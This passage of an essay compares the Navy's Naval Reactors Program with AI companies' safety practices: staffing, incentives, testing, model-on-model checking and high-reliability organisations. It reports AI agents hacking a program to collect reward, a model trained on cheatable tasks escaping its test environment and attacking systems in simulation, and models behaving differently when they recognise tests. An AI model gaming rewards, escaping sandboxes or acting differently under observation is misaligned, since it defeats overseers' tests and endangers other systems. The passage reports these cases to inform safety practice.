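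Rickover chose his engineers himself and, according to Yang, made each one follow a study plan of 854 hours, or 16 hours a week. He wanted them to stay for years. AI companies also choose their staff carefully but have more trouble keeping them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta was offering some of his people signing bonuses of $100 million. Engineers who left Naval Reactors could not build submarines for anyone else in the country, but an AI engineer who disagrees with a pause can do the same work for a rival.

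Developers also have no real counterpart to the Program's fixed-fee contracts. They earn money by releasing better models, and a company about to sell shares has even more reason to do so. They can still choose to give up some speed, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026 when it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new features. A government project could go further and pay its contractors a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing a model early.

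In AI development, agents now do some of the work that a crew would do on a ship. Nobody can interview them as Rickover interviewed officers, so developers have to train and test them instead. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the wrong thing, as when an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Sailors at Charleston passed exams in much the same way, by sharing answers.

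Anthropic tested where such rewards can lead by training a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several models Anthropic had released misbehaved to the same degree. The idea that small violations predict disasters is disputed for people. This experiment gives it some support for AI models, though it was a simulation and the researchers deliberately used unusually bad training.

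### Where reactors and AI models differ

The Program produced 27 plant designs in the 55 years to 2003, nearly all of them cooled by pressurized water. OpenAI went from its first model with "high" hacking ability to its first with "critical" ability in the seven months to September 2026. Submarine crews can learn from a mistake on a similar submarine for decades, but the model that caused an AI incident may be obsolete before investigators finish their report. Some lessons do carry over between models, since unsolvable tasks and rewards for cheating caused trouble in different models at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

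Navy engineers can also use physics to calculate how a reactor will respond when its cooling water heats up, but developers of a new AI model have mostly test results. In one set of simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Days later, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

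The Navy's clean record has the same limit, but the Navy also has calculations to support it. An AI model may also recognize a test and behave differently, which a reactor can't do. Anthropic's audits before release did not lead it to expect misbehavior as severe as it later found, and Anthropic calls the field "unsettled science".

Models are also taking over the work of checking other models. OpenAI already uses automated investigators to examine its agents' behavior and expects models to do most of its security work soon. Anthropic has had Claude develop ways to correct misbehavior in other models, but cautions that the experiment involved narrow failures and didn't test whether the improvements would last through further training.

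The Program depends on engineers who can defend the decisions they sign. If one AI model writes an analysis and another checks it, the engineer who signs may understand little of the analysis or the check. The Bettis and Knolls laboratories could check each other's designs because different people worked in them, but two models that a company trained in similar ways could miss the same errors.

### The argument over high-reliability laboratories

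Some writers on AI safety want AI companies to become high-reliability organizations of the kind that the Berkeley researchers studied. A common plan in the industry is to use today's models to help make the next ones safe, which they say works only if the company is prepared to stop at every step. They argue that everyone with real influence, including the engineers, has to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. They also argue that the company has to rank it among its top three priorities, because people will drop a lower priority whenever a deadline approaches.

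This kind of change has been slow elsewhere. Genesis Health System, which had five hospitals in Iowa, reported a large fall in serious safety failures after about eight years of deliberate effort. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the measure depends on what the hospitals counted as normal care. Hospitals also had an easier task, since their staff could see a harmed patient and nobody wanted to harm one. If AGI arrives before the end of the decade, a company that began in 2026 would not have eight years.

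Companies can change particular controls much faster. Most of Anthropic's teams met the goals of its spring security drive within a few months. But the drive overlooked tests that outside partners were running, so a quick campaign can fix the problems it targets and leave others unfixed.

Skeptics reply that most of these practices come from industries that already understand their machines. Checklists help pilots because people know what belongs on them. Researchers who have to follow rules that don't fit their work will sign the forms and stop paying attention, and the organization will believe it is safer than it is. In laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, people may stop paying attention even when the rules are sensible. By one secondhand account, trained scientists in protective suits put off replacing filters because nothing had gone wrong before. Some skeptics also think running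 a nuclear plant is an easier problem than developing AI.

These objections are strong against copying the Program's specifications and margins, but weaker against copying its reporting and readiness to stop work. OpenAI's staff did not need a theory of how models think to report in May that agents were on the internet, or to stop an evaluation in June while they found out why. They needed to know whom to tell and to expect that person to act.

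Others would look to companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars, because they also create new things under pressure. Such a company often has more testers than designers and rewards the testers for finding important faults. It may let its cars drive only in certain places and weather at first, then widen the limits as evidence accumulates. Rickover did something similar with the *Nautilus*, which outside reviewers approved one stage at a time. A testing team with no stake in finishing OpenAI's July evaluation might have looked at the earlier results and asked why the evaluation still contained 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.
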